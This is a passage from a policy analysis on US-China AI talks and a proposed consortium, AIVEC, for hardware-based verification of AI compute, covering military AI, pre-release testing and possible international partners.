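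Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer co-ordination on AI safety risks, and that two Chinese ministries opposed the new chip rule. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

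The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (聯合新聞網, part of Taiwan's United Daily News group). As of early December, it was unclear whether that round had taken place.

All this is far from a pacing agreement, and it may not go much further soon. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship can support. The Institute for Progress wants the two governments to use the dialogue to discuss which verification technologies they would accept, and whether they would audit each other directly or rely on a third party. That discussion would take little effort, and AIVEC would not have to guess the answers.

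AIVEC could also help with the topics already under discussion. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test, Washington would need to show that it had not ordered an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, finds it unclear how either government could reassure the other in such a case. A fingerprinted record of the data centre's jobs might help to show which model was running and what instructions it had received. The record couldn't prove that nobody had given a spoken order, but it would be better evidence than a verbal assurance over the phone.

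The United States and China could also cooperate on testing AI systems before release. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary for the Chinese news site Caixin (财新网), Gilad Abiri argues that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. To rely on the other's tests, each government needs to know that the model in use is the one that passed. This is among the claims closest to being checkable, and proving it reveals less about military work than a record of training would.

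### Finding partners outside Washington and London

China objects to exclusive groups of countries in AI, and AIVEC could easily become one. In November, a foreign ministry spokeswoman who was asked about a US supply-chain agreement with nine other countries said that countries should not form closed, exclusive circles in AI (曾, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, China News Service, 2026). In September, the ministry said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and that it was willing to keep talking to Washington (俄罗斯卫星通讯社, the Chinese service of Russia's state agency Sputnik, *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制*, 2026). Trump has said that he opposes any "globalist regulation", so a project under the UN's name might gain support in Beijing and lose it in Washington.

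The Institute for Progress also proposes working through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of national AI institutes. Its founding members in 2024 were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them. The Institute wants the network to co-operate with China and other non-members on common verification methods, partly because American and Chinese companies use large amounts of computing in other countries. A data centre in a third country would have to admit inspectors under that country's laws, so the government there also needs to understand the devices.

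The network's members know how to test models, but few have shown that they can test hardware. The network could help AIVEC mainly by confirming results. If engineers in Singapore and Japan could build a tap from the published design and reproduce its test scores, a Chinese reviewer would have stronger evidence than an American assurance. But most members are US allies, so their approval would not replace China's own inspection.

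Participants at the Berkeley workshop in early 2026 found that mainland China had a small but growing AI safety community and essentially no community working on verification for treaties. Chinese AI companies mostly did not express serious concern about AI's risks in public, though the participants could not tell whether this reflected their views or their caution. Some senior Chinese scientists are interested in verification. In September 2024, the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed a statement in Venice that called for global funding of research on AI safety and verification.

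AIVEC would struggle to find Chinese engineers to share the work, which weakens the case for full joint development now. The shortage also makes early contact more valuable, because a government without its own experts has little basis for trusting a device. A US government prize could not pay a Chinese team in cash, but a private AIVEC might be able to if sanctions and export law allowed it. Nuclear and chemical inspectors, network engineers and chip testers in China already have many of the necessary skills.

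Milton suggests that Britain begin multilateral talks on joint technical designs, aim for international verification experiments in 2027 and make verification central to that year's AI summit in Geneva. These dates are ambitious, because the Joint Verification Experiment took nine months even though two leaders backed it and the main methods already worked. A smaller experiment would be more realistic. It could use a rack of H200s in Singapore or Switzerland and one public model, with American and Chinese teams each bringing their own tap. AIVEC would need legal advice before inviting anyone, and at least one Chinese institution willing to take part.
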